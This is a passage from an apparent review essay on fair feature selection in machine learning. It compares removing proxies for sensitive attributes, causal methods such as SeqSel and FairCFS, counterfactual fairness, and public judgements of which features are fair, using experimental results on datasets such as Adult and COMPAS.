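Flipping labels widened the gap a great deal where the proxies were strong. On Adult, the gender gap rose from 0.08 to 0.55. Where the proxies were weak, even flipping every positive label made no statistically significant difference. The gap went from 0.05 to 0.09 on Folktables and from 0.17 to 0.15 on COMPAS.

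### Why strong proxies make label bias worse

The pattern follows from how a classifier learns from flipped labels. Suppose someone has flipped a share f of group B's positive labels. Among people with features x,

P(recorded Y = 1 | x) = P(true Y = 1 | x) × [1 − f × P(S = B | x, true Y = 1)]

The last probability is the share of group B among the people with those features who truly have a positive label. If x reveals group membership, this share is 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, and all of the bias falls on B. If x carries no information about group membership, the share is the same for everyone, and the two groups share the bias.

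Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least a 50% chance of repaying. Its applicants all have a true chance of 75% and are split evenly between groups A and B, but 40% of group B's repaid loans are wrongly recorded as defaults. A classifier that can identify the groups estimates a 75% chance for members of A and approves them, but estimates 45% for members of B and refuses them. A classifier that can't tell the groups apart estimates 60% for everyone and approves them all. In this example, removing all the proxies protects group B from the bias.

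With more bias, the protection fails in a less visible way. If all of B's good records are wrongly marked as bad, the classifier that can't tell the groups apart gives everyone 37.5% and refuses them all. The gap is zero because creditworthy members of group A have lost their loans too. Something similar happened in some of the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. As they flipped labels, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell along with the other group's on COMPAS, German Credit and Folktables, but stayed fairly stable on Adult, Communities and Crime and both sets of images. The small gap on COMPAS under full flipping therefore doesn't show that the classifier coped well with the bias.

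Group size also matters. Only 11% of the people in the Folktables data belong to the disadvantaged group, so when the features barely identify them, flipping their labels has little effect on anyone's score. The eight pairs differ in many ways like this, so the table alone isn't enough to show that proxy strength causes the pattern. The logistic regression used to measure proxy strength on the tabular data may also have missed some of what those features reveal about group membership.

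The removal experiments are better evidence because they vary proxy strength within one dataset. Each time Ceccon and colleagues dropped a feature, the gap grew more slowly with label bias, both on Adult (with gender as S) and on Folktables. The change was larger on Adult, which had stronger proxies. In a separate test without flipped labels, they dropped only the feature most correlated with S. This sharply reduced the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps on Adult with marital status as S, but made hardly any difference on Folktables. Removing the top proxy seems to help most when it is much stronger than the rest.

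Their results on the composition of the training data suggest a similar mechanism. When they flipped 20% of the positive labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether narrowed the gap for six of the eight pairs, presumably because the classifier no longer saw the biased labels. Most of these changes were well within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for it.

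Label bias was random here, but in practice it is unlikely to be. If doctors mostly miss the mild cases of a disease in one group, the label errors depend on the features, and the simple formula no longer applies. Developers also rarely have test data with correct labels, so the harm can easily go unnoticed.

### What full independence costs

Parikh and colleagues object to removing all information about S, mainly because doing so forces demographic parity, whether or not the developer wants it. If the inputs are statistically independent of S, nobody can use them to predict S better than chance. Anything computed from those inputs, including the decision, is then also independent of S, so both groups must have the same approval rate.

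Now let π be a group's base rate and e the share of its members about whom the classifier is wrong. If 72% of a group would repay and the lender approves 60%, it must be wrong about at least 12% of them. In general, e is at least |π − p|, and adding the two groups together gives

e(a) + e(b) ≥ |π(a) − p| + |π(b) − p| ≥ |π(a) − π(b)|

If a lender must approve equal shares of two groups, the groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in their base rates. In the lender example, the base rates are 72% and 48%, so the error rates must sum to at least 24 percentage points. Better data cannot lower this minimum. With 100 applicants in each group, even a lender who knew exactly who would repay might approve all 72 good payers in group A and 72 people in group B, 24 of whom would default. All the errors would then be in group B, which the bound allows.

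Equalized odds becomes nearly impossible too. A group's approval rate is

π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

If the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates but different base rates, their approval rates can match only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Approval would then be unrelated to repayment.

Parikh and colleagues tested these predictions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They first widened the difference in base rates by deleting half the positive cases from the group that had fewer (women, in the X-ray data). On Adult, this left base rates of 6% for women and 31% for men. The table compares ordinary training with their strongest removal of S.

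| Dataset | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUC for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Dutch census | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
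| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

The demographic parity gap nearly vanished in every case, as the proof implies. The equalized odds gap grew on four of the tabular datasets but shrank on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks, where the AUC for the label barely fell. Removal was incomplete, since a separate classifier could still predict S with an AUC of 0.58 on Adult and above 0.6 on the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had failed to remove S fully. The X-ray results could fit that explanation, but they also show that much of S can sometimes be removed with little loss of AUC for the label.

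The Adult result also depends on the threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced true and false positives, about 0.2 on Adult. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, removal reduces the equalized odds gap from 0.39 to 0.06, but this is because the model then predicts a high income for very few people of either sex. The damage to the scores is clearer in their calibration. After removal, the model overestimated women's average chance of a high income by about 12 percentage points and underestimated men's by about 11.

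#### Independence within each label class

A weaker requirement is that the inputs be independent of S among people with the same label. Nobody could then use the inputs to tell the groups apart among people who repay, or among people who default. The inputs could still differ between the groups overall because a larger share of one group repays. By the same reasoning as before, this requirement guarantees equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

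On Adult, the method reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.08, while the AUC for the label fell only to 0.86. On the Dutch census, Taiwanese credit and COMPAS data, the gap fell to between 0.01 and 0.04, again with little loss of accuracy. The method did not help on Communities and Crime, where one group is very small. These figures call for some caution, because a list of individual runs in the same paper shows gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult for what appears to be the same method. This discrepancy does not affect the guarantee, but it makes the size of the practical improvement less certain.

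Independence within classes also has drawbacks. It generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, and it can erase real differences among people who share a label. If the women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than the men, the method has to make the two groups of patients look alike, so the same score means a different severity for each sex. The method also offers no protection against biased labels, because it uses those labels to determine who should look alike.

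#### What carries over to dropping features

Parikh and colleagues altered the models' internal representations rather than dropping columns. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer achieved independence, so it also applies to dropping features until the remaining ones can't predict S. The figures don't carry over to feature selection, because a representation can keep part of a column, as recoding "husband" as "spouse" does, while feature selection has to keep or discard the whole column. The best possible representation is therefore at least as accurate as the best subset of columns with the same degree of independence, though a particular method may fall short of it.

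Partial removal has a weaker bound. If a demographic parity gap of g remains, the error rates must sum to at least the difference in base rates minus g. Parikh and colleagues found that all the models they trained in the ordinary way encoded S more strongly than accurate prediction required. They recommend reducing that excess without trying to remove all information about S. For someone choosing features, this would mean dropping first names and keeping at least some postcodes.

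Removing proxies can even hinder demographic parity when there are reasons to keep some accuracy. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result about developers who can't use S when making predictions. In that case, the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity infers S from the other features and corrects for it, which it couldn't do without proxies.

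### Are the base rates real?

Ceccon and colleagues found that removing proxies reduced harm, while Parikh and colleagues found that removing information about S often increased it. The results differ partly because the two groups treat different labels as correct. On Adult, Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the women with high incomes, which left a base rate of 6% among women, and treated the remaining labels as correct in both training and testing. Using Ceccon and colleagues' method to flip half of the women's positive labels would also leave a recorded base rate of about 6%, but the classifier would then be tested against the original labels, under which 11% of women had high incomes.

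A developer who saw only the training data would find it very hard to tell whether the low base rate is real or comes from label bias. If it is real, the error bound describes real mistakes, such as loans to people who will default. If it comes from label bias, some of the apparent mistakes are correct decisions about people whose records are wrong. Ceccon and colleagues propose a statistical warning sign for label bias, based on how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases in each group, but acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data in which the groups really differ. The developer would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as a second medical examination of people whose records show no illness.

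## The case for choosing features by their causal role

Proxy strength doesn't show why the features predict the sensitive attribute, and the reason can matter. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and the gap disappears when one compares men and women within the same department (Ling, Xu and colleagues, 2023). An applicant's choice of department is a proxy for sex. Whether an admissions classifier may use it depends on whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through that choice, which no measure of correlation can determine.

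Researchers who take the causal approach start from a diagram of which variables affect which, and keep or drop each feature according to its place in the diagram. This can preserve useful features that a developer who removes proxies would drop, but only if the diagram is correct.

### Reading a causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow X → Z means that X directly affects Z. The arrows never form a loop. The descendants of S are all the variables that one can reach from S by following arrows forwards. Suppose a lender's data follow this graph:

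- S → postcode → Y
- S → surname
- S → loan amount → monthly payment → Y
- past defaults → Y

For instance, segregated housing could explain the arrow from S to postcode, and different reasons for borrowing could explain the one from S to loan amount.

Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone predict the other. X and S are conditionally independent given Z if, among people with the same Z, knowing S doesn't help predict X:

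P(X | S, Z) = P(X | Z)

In the earlier example with two postcodes, repayment was independent of group given the postcode, but not independent of group overall.

A causal graph shows which independences to expect. Information can travel between two variables along any path that joins them, whichever way the arrows point, unless something blocks the path. Three patterns cover every case:

- In a chain, such as S → loan amount → monthly payment, S predicts the payment only through the loan amount. Among people who borrow the same amount it predicts nothing, so holding the loan amount fixed blocks the path.
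- In a fork, such as surname ← S → postcode, a surname predicts a postcode because both depend on S. Holding S fixed blocks the path.
- In a collider, such as postcode → Y ← past defaults, two causes of the same outcome need not be related, so the path starts out blocked. Holding Y fixed opens it. If someone defaulted despite living in a good postcode, a bad credit history becomes a likelier explanation.

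A set of variables d-separates X from S if holding the set fixed blocks every path between them, and X and S are then independent given that set. Most methods also assume the converse, known as faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data results from a blocked path rather than from two influences that happen to cancel.

### Counterfactual fairness and admissible features

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), require that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group:

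P(Ŷ(S ← a) = y | x, s) = P(Ŷ(S ← b) = y | x, s)

Here x and s are the person's actual features and group, and Ŷ(S ← b) is the decision in the imagined case where S is b. Unawareness involves changing only the entry for S on the form, whereas counterfactual fairness also involves changing everything S affects, so the person may have a different postcode, surname and loan amount.

A classifier meets this standard if it uses only features that do not descend from S, because changing S cannot change them. The lender could then use only past defaults. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) points out that in some cases most or all features descend from S, so the rule leaves little or nothing to predict with.

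The rule can also be too lax. A mother's race affects her child's race but does not descend from it, so the rule would let a classifier use it as an excellent proxy. Kusner and colleagues replied that the fault would lie with the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the mother's race too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) lets the modeller decide, after seeing the graph, which ancestors of S to add to the list, if any. The example also shows how counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. If nothing affects S, then features that do not descend from S are independent of it, and decisions based on them have no demographic parity gap. But the gap can be large when the classifier uses a feature that affects S, such as the mother's race.

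A less severe standard lets S influence the decision through features that somebody has declared acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) called these resolving variables, and Salimi and colleagues (2019) called them admissible. The definition by Salimi and colleagues, as Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, restate it, uses imagined interventions. The expression do(K = k) means setting K to the value k by hand, which cuts every arrow into K. A classifier is K-fair if

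P(Ŷ = y | do(S = a), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(S = b), do(K = k))

for every value k. It is justifiably fair if this holds for every set K that contains all the admissible features. In the graph, it is enough that every route along the arrows from S to the decision passes through an admissible feature. A lender that declares the loan amount admissible may therefore use the monthly payment too, because S affects the payment only through the loan amount. The postcode stays out.

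Feature selection cannot separate acceptable from unacceptable influences of a sensitive attribute when both act through the same feature. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes an admissions committee that accepts the influence of race through academic preparation but not through access to test coaching. Preparation and coaching both affect the same test score, so the committee cannot get what it wants by keeping or dropping the score. Path-specific fairness can express the committee's distinction because it permits the influence of a sensitive attribute along some causal paths and forbids it along others.

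### Selection by independence tests

Developers rarely have a causal graph. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that they can often manage without one. The SeqSel algorithm takes a dataset, the sensitive attribute and a list of admissible features, and runs conditional independence tests in two phases:

1. Keep every feature that is independent of S given some subset of the admissible features, which may be the empty set.
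2. Among the rest, keep every feature that is independent of Y given the admissible features and everything that phase one kept.

Features that pass phase one add no information about S beyond what the admissible features contain. Features that pass phase two may contain information about S, but they don't help predict Y, so the best possible classifier would not use them. The tests give the following results for the lender, with the loan amount as the only admissible feature.

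| Feature | Phase one: independent of S? | Phase two: independent of Y? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | Yes, given loan amount | Not tested | Kept |
| Past defaults | Yes | Not tested | Kept |
| Postcode | No | No | Dropped |
| Surname | No | No | Dropped |

The surname fails phase two even though it has no arrow to Y, because the test holds neither S nor the postcode fixed, which leaves the path surname ← S → postcode → Y open. With the repayment rates of the earlier example, a surname that revealed the group exactly would separate people who repay 72% of the time from people who repay 48% of the time. The surname would add nothing to the prediction if the lender used the postcode, but a lender that gives up the postcode has to give up the surname too.

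If there were no arrow from postcode to Y, the postcode and the surname would still reveal the group, but neither would help predict repayment once the lender knew the loan amount, the payment and past defaults. Both would pass phase two, so SeqSel would keep them.

Keeping the phase-two features is safe only if the classifier ignores them. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for phase two depends on an optimal classifier, and in their experiments the trained classifiers gave some weight to several phase-two features. Retraining on different labels could also lead the classifier to use the surname, as with any unused proxy. An ideal classifier would gain nothing from these features, so a cautious developer could stop after phase one.

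#### Testing features in groups

SeqSel tests features one at a time. GrpSel, a faster version, tests all of them together and keeps them all if they pass. If they fail, it splits them at random into two halves and tests each half, repeating this for any half that fails until it reaches single features. If one feature out of 64 depends on S and there are no admissible features, SeqSel needs 64 tests in phase one, while GrpSel needs 13, one for the whole set and two in each of six rounds of splitting.

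Galhotra and colleagues tried both algorithms on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and a survey of American medical spending, where the task was to predict hospital visits and race was the sensitive attribute. The table shows how many tests each algorithm needed, as well as the conditional mutual information between S and the label, and between S and the classifier's decision after GrpSel had chosen the features. This quantity measures how much S adds to what the admissible features reveal about the label or decision, and it is zero when S adds nothing.

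| Dataset | S and label | S and decision | Tests, SeqSel | Tests, GrpSel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 | 23 |
| German Credit | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS | 0.01 | 0.0 | 257 | 83 |
| Medical spending, one admissible feature | 0.015 | 0.0 | 343 | 247 |
| Medical spending, two admissible features | 0.014 | 0.0 | 420 | 390 |

Group testing saves most when few features fail, which may be why it helped so little on the medical data.

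Running fewer tests also means fewer features are dropped by mistake. A test with a threshold of 0.01 wrongly fails about one in a hundred independent features. On artificial data with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features that were independent of S, while GrpSel dropped fewer than five.

Wrongly keeping a proxy is the more worrying mistake, and small samples make it likely. The hundred weak proxies described earlier each have a correlation of 0.10 with S. In a sample of 800 people, the size of the German Credit training set in these experiments, a simple correlation test with a significance threshold of 0.01 would detect each one about 60% of the time. The test would miss around 40 of them, and together those 40 would predict S with an AUC of about 0.81.

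### Does causal fairness imply group fairness?

The figures for conditional mutual information are encouraging, but they compare the decision with the label, not with the decision of a classifier trained on all the features. A classifier that approved everybody would also score zero. Galhotra and colleagues compared the selected features with the full set on a different measure, the difference between groups in true and false positive rates. The differences were largest when the classifier used every feature and smaller when SeqSel or GrpSel chose the features.

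COMPAS was the exception. Its admissible features were age, number of prior convictions and severity of the charge. The conditional mutual information fell to zero, but a bias in error rates remained, which Galhotra and colleagues attribute to a correlation between an admissible feature and race.

That result is hard to reconcile with their statement that causal fairness implies group fairness. The two-postcode example shows why the statement fails if small loans take the place of the north and large loans the place of the south. With the same numbers, the lender now approves only small loans. If loan size is admissible, this classifier is causally fair and its conditional mutual information is exactly zero, but the gap in approvals is still 60 points and the equal opportunity gap is still 56.

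A conditional mutual information of zero guarantees only that people with the same admissible features have the same approval rate in every group. If there are no admissible features, this is demographic parity, which generally rules out equalized odds when base rates differ. So whether a causally fair classifier narrows the gap between groups depends largely on which features the developer declares admissible.

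### Methods that need no list of admissible features

Ling and colleagues object to relying on a developer's list of admissible features. They show that the same feature can count as fair or unfair depending on which other feature the developer declares admissible, and they see no clear criterion for the choice. Their alternative, FairCFS, uses Markov blankets. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The variable is independent of all other variables given its blanket. FairCFS finds the blankets of Y and S, then selects features from the blanket of Y that are independent of S given all or part of the blanket of S.

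FairCFS works well on the lender's graph. The Markov blanket of Y contains the postcode, the monthly payment and past defaults, and FairCFS drops the postcode because S affects it directly. It selects nearly the same features as SeqSel without requiring anyone to declare the loan amount admissible.

But suppose the postcode affects repayment only through the value of the applicant's house: S → postcode → house value → Y. House value is independent of S given the postcode, and the postcode belongs to the blanket of S, so FairCFS keeps house value. The classifier is not given the postcode, but if house values follow postcodes closely, house value restores most of the postcode's effect on decisions. By definition, every feature outside the blanket of S is independent of S given that blanket, so FairCFS cannot reject any of them except by accident. It removes features directly linked to S and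 keeps those one step further away. In effect, it treats the postcode as admissible, although nobody has decided that it should be.

Ling and colleagues report that FairCFS is fairer than SeqSel at comparable accuracy. Their results for logistic regression look less impressive next to the accuracy of giving everyone the more common label. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists the class ratios needed to calculate that accuracy. The gap in the table is the demographic parity gap.

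| Dataset | Accuracy, same answer for all | Accuracy, SeqSel | Accuracy, FairCFS | Gap, SeqSel | Gap, FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 70.0% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS, gender | 54.5% | 63.0% | 57.2% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, gender | 77.9% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Law School, race | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Students, mathematics, gender | 67.1% | 82.1% | 91.9% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
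| Students, Portuguese, gender | 84.6% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The task on the Law School data is to predict who passes the bar exam, and *Reranking individuals* (2024) gives the pass rate as 88.97%. FairCFS has an accuracy of 0.8897 on this data and a gap of exactly zero. The obvious explanation is that the classifier predicted a pass for everyone. The credit card figures match in the same way. FairCFS clearly beat predicting the same outcome for everyone only on the two student datasets, which have 395 and 649 people, and on one of those its gap was larger than SeqSel's.

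*Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) deals with features that arrive one at a time, as when a bank keeps inventing new signals of fraud. Its algorithm, SFCF, maintains one graph around S and another around Y. It drops every feature linked to S, even indirectly. Some features that looked redundant alongside the dropped ones may now help predict Y, so SFCF restores those that have no link to S. Zhang and colleagues call the surviving features admissible, meaning only that S does not predict them, so SFCF is closer to removing proxies than to SeqSel.

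Averaged over five datasets, the equalized odds gap was 0.22 with all the features, 0.15 without the sensitive attribute and 0.10 with SFCF. Accuracy was 79%, 79% and 75%, respectively. Compared with leaving out the sensitive attribute, SFCF had a significantly smaller gap on two of the five datasets and significantly lower accuracy on three. On one dataset, it kept one of 12 features and was 55% accurate.

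### Who decides what is admissible?

If the lender also declared the postcode admissible, SeqSel would keep the surname too, and the gap due to postcodes would return in full. Declaring a single feature admissible can therefore undo the procedure, and reasonable people disagree about which features are admissible. Galhotra and colleagues treated occupation and working hours as admissible in the Adult dataset, although many people would count pressure on women to take worse-paid or part-time jobs as part of the discrimination. Prior convictions in the COMPAS dataset are open to Mayson's objection about unequal arrests.

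Expertise doesn't always settle whether to keep a feature, because the same feature can carry both legitimate information and information about race. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, imagine a town whose economy depends on one factory that is about to close. The postcode is then a legitimate guide to who will struggle to repay, since current wealth doesn't reflect the coming closure, but it is also a proxy for race. They propose adding an unrecorded factor to the model, here local economic conditions, and estimating it from the postcode and the label. The method then blocks the postcode's direct influence and keeps that of the estimated factor. It has to assume that the factor is independent of S, which is race in this example. That may be roughly true when a single factory closes, but it is plainly false where employers have avoided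 minority neighbourhoods for decades.

Defenders of the causal approach accept that someone has to judge which features are admissible. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* calls the choice of protected attributes a value judgement that no automated procedure should make, and one can say the same of the choice of admissible features. This seems a good reply to Ling and colleagues, because FairCFS also depends on such judgements but leaves them implicit. A written list of admissible features at least gives a regulator or a rejected applicant something specific to dispute. But the developer gains from a long list, so may not be the right person to write it.

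### Untestable graphs and hidden variables

Applying counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, as *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) acknowledges, and data alone rarely determine one. The chain S → loan amount → payment, the same chain with both arrows reversed, and the fork S ← loan amount → payment all imply the same independences. Common sense rules out the last two, since taking out a loan doesn't change anyone's race. And a developer who wants to use only features that S does not affect needs to know which features descend from S, but not how the others affect one another. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) studies the case where the causal graph is only partly known.

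SeqSel does not require drawing the causal graph, but it still relies on assumptions about it, the most important of which is faithfulness. Suppose each applicant has two account flags, u and v. Flag u is random, and v is the same as u for group A and the opposite of u for group B. Neither flag predicts the group on its own, but together they reveal it exactly. SeqSel would keep both. GrpSel would reject the pair when testing it as a group, but would then split it, test each flag alone, and keep both. Exact cancellation like this must be rare in real data, but near-cancellation is enough to make a test on a small sample miss the dependence.

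Colliders cause the opposite mistake. Suppose income affects both the loan amount and the monthly payment, and S does not affect income. The loan amount is a collider on the path S → loan amount ← income → payment, so holding it fixed opens the path. Among people who borrow the same amount, the group then carries information about income, and therefore about the payment. The payment fails both phases, although S affects it only through an admissible feature. Galhotra and colleagues found one such feature in a simulated graph of 1,000 variables, and they concede that only an experiment, in which someone changes the variables, could identify it as safe.

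Sometimes the dataset holds a collider fixed, as German Credit does by including only accepted borrowers. If the bank favoured older applicants and applicants with savings, the young people it accepted would tend to have more savings than the older ones, even if savings didn't vary with age among all applicants. An independence test on the accepted borrowers would show a link between age and savings that the bank's selection had created.

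### Can race be a cause?

An arrow out of S has a clear meaning only if one can say what changing S while leaving the person otherwise the same would involve. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and note that researchers who treat race as a cause must specify what changing someone's race means. *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to have that sex as a social status. If living in certain neighbourhoods is part of what being Black means in a segregated city, then an arrow from race to neighbourhood connects two descriptions of the same thing.

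One common reply is to study the perception of race instead. A researcher can change the name on a job application, or hide an applicant's appearance, and see whether the employer's decision changes. This gives discrimination by the employer a clear meaning, but doesn't clarify the arrow from race to postcode in a causal diagram. That arrow depends on a lifetime of treatment by other people, and causal feature selection mostly deals with arrows of that kind.

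Even if the objection is right, a developer can still run the independence tests. They can check whether S predicts a feature among people with the same loan amount, whatever S is. But the tests would then measure only correlation, and the developer would need some other reason to think that passing them makes a feature fair.

### Policies that are worse on every stated aim

Suppose everyone accepts the graph and the list. Nilforoshan and colleagues found that causally fair decisions can still be worse than the alternatives by every standard that the decision-maker cares about. In their example, 100,000 hypothetical students apply to a college. Race affects their educational opportunities, which affect both their academic preparation and their test scores, and preparation affects whether they graduate. The college sees only race and the test score. It has a limited number of places, and it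 values admitting an applicant with features x at

u(x) = P(graduates | x) + λ × (1 if x is in the target group, otherwise 0)

Officials may disagree about the size of λ, the weight on diversity, but none of them gives it a negative value. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy with the same limit on places is better for all of these officials. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy counterfactual or path-specific fairness are dominated in this way. In the example, the college could have had both more graduates and a more diverse class.

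Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because it forces the college to hold a lottery. To see why, let d(x) be the chance of admission for an applicant with features x, and take the applicant x* with the highest chance. Fairness requires that

d(x*) = the average of d over the people x* might have been in the other group

An average can equal the highest value only if every value in it does. Race affects test scores in such varied ways that x*, who has the highest chance of admission, might have had any score as a member of the other group, so everyone in that group must have the highest chance too. The same requirement gives the same result for anyone else, so the college has to admit all applicants with equal probability.

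The rule against using descendants of S gives the same result more directly. The test score is a descendant of race, so the college must drop it and has no features left. If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it would have to admit people by age alone. The college could still use the score if a change of race would shift every score by the same number of points, but it would need a different cut-off for each group and would have to know each applicant's race.

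This criticism applies less to the admissible standard. Suppose the college declares the test score admissible and applies one cut-off to everybody, and that in each group a higher score means a better chance of graduating. If applicants from the target group at the cut-off are more likely to graduate than the other applicants there, the college could admit a few more of them and a few fewer of the others, increasing both diversity and the number of graduates. If they are less likely to graduate, swapping applicants in either direction increases one and reduces the other, so the single cut-off is not dominated. In the linear model used earlier for unawareness, the cut-off is dominated when γ is negative, meaning that the disadvantaged group does better than its features suggest.

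One can reject the whole comparison by arguing that fairness is not a matter of graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong for the college to reward the advantages of a good school might accept fewer graduates and less diversity. The lottery is harder to defend this way, because it gives a well-prepared applicant from the target group no better chance than anyone else. Nilforoshan and colleagues would keep causal reasoning but use it to predict how each policy would affect graduation and diversity, and let the college choose among policies on that basis.

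## The case for choosing features by fairness scores or public judgement

A developer who selects features by their causal role needs somebody to decide which influences of race or sex are acceptable. The developer could instead ask the public which features a classifier may use, or measure how much each feature adds to accuracy and to the gap between groups, and have a program choose. Neither method needs a causal graph, although people who disagree about a feature often disagree about causes.

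### Asking people which features are fair

In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) distinguish the fairness of decisions from the fairness of the process behind them. People may object to a feature because it is private, irrelevant, hard to measure or outside a person's control, regardless of how it affects the gap between groups.

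The study surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. It asked whether using each feature is fair, whether it is fair if it makes the predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair if it makes one group more likely than another to be wrongly rated high-risk. One survey covered nine features from COMPAS, and the other covered 30 from records of New York police stops in 2011, where the task is to predict whether the person has an illegal weapon. For each dataset, 200 people judged every feature.

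The process fairness of a set of features F is the share of people who accept all of them:

process fairness(F) = people who accept every feature in F / people asked

The basic version uses the answers to the first question. A second version uses the answers to the second question instead for any feature that raises accuracy, and a third uses the answers to the third question for any feature that widens the difference in error rates.

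*The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) gives the percentages for COMPAS from a smaller survey of 100 people. The survey's third question was about a feature that makes Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk.

| Feature | Fair even if it raises disparity | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 83% | 95% | 93% |
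| Description of the charge | 71% | 86% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 53% | 65% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Age | 32% | 44% | 61% |
| Gender | 24% | 26% | 55% |
| Race | 17% | 21% | 42% |

#### Trading acceptance against accuracy

Adding a feature can only lower process fairness, and the loss shrinks as the set grows, because some of the people who object to the new feature have already rejected the set. Gender alone lowers process fairness by 74 points. Adding it to a set that already contains race can lower process fairness by at most 21 points, since only 21% of people still accept that set. Process unfairness (one minus process fairness) is therefore submodular, the mathematical term for a quantity whose increments diminish in this way. Accuracy is roughly submodular too,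 because each new feature tends to add less than the one before.

With 30 features there are about 1.1 billion subsets, too many to train a classifier on each. For submodular quantities, fast algorithms can approximate the most accurate subset whose unfairness stays below a chosen limit, or the fairest subset that reaches a chosen accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared such algorithms with an exhaustive search over the nine COMPAS features and over the 16 most informative police features, and the results were close to the best possible. When the algorithm had to reach a minimum accuracy, it sometimes fell short, by at most 0.006.

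The property also has an odd consequence. Once a set contains one very unpopular feature, adding others is nearly free.

In the 2016 study, a classifier that used no features was right 55.6% of the time. The most accurate of the 512 subsets reached 68.1%, using age, gender, race and three counts of past offences, but only 12% of people accepted all its features. A classifier that used only the number of prior offences reached 63.0%, and 95% of people accepted that feature. Choosing the most acceptable feature therefore loses about 40% of the accuracy gained by the best subset. Age accounts for much of the loss. In the 2018 study, accuracy rose sharply once the limit on unfairness was loose enough to allow the use of age.

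#### The effect on group gaps

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also measured outcome unfairness, the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white people plus the difference in false negative rates. In both datasets, feature subsets with high process fairness also had low outcome unfairness, probably because the features most people accepted carried little information about race. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold in general.

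There are other reasons to doubt that it would. Only 64 of the 512 COMPAS subsets leave out age, gender and race, and every feature in those 64 describes a criminal record or a current charge, so the COMPAS result is about one kind of information. Weak classifiers also tend to have small gaps, and the classifier with no features has none. A small gap also didn't require public approval. The most accurate subset, which 88% of people rejected, had an outcome unfairness of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues count as a good result.

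### Disagreement and mistaken beliefs

An obvious objection to relying on public judgement is that the public doesn't agree. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. The sample included 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people who roughly matched the census. Among the workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges in a bail decision, and 94% accepted the defendant's own criminal history. They split 46% to 44% on personality, and 71% thought it unfair to use education and behaviour at school. The census-matched sample ranked the features similarly, but its members agreed even less.

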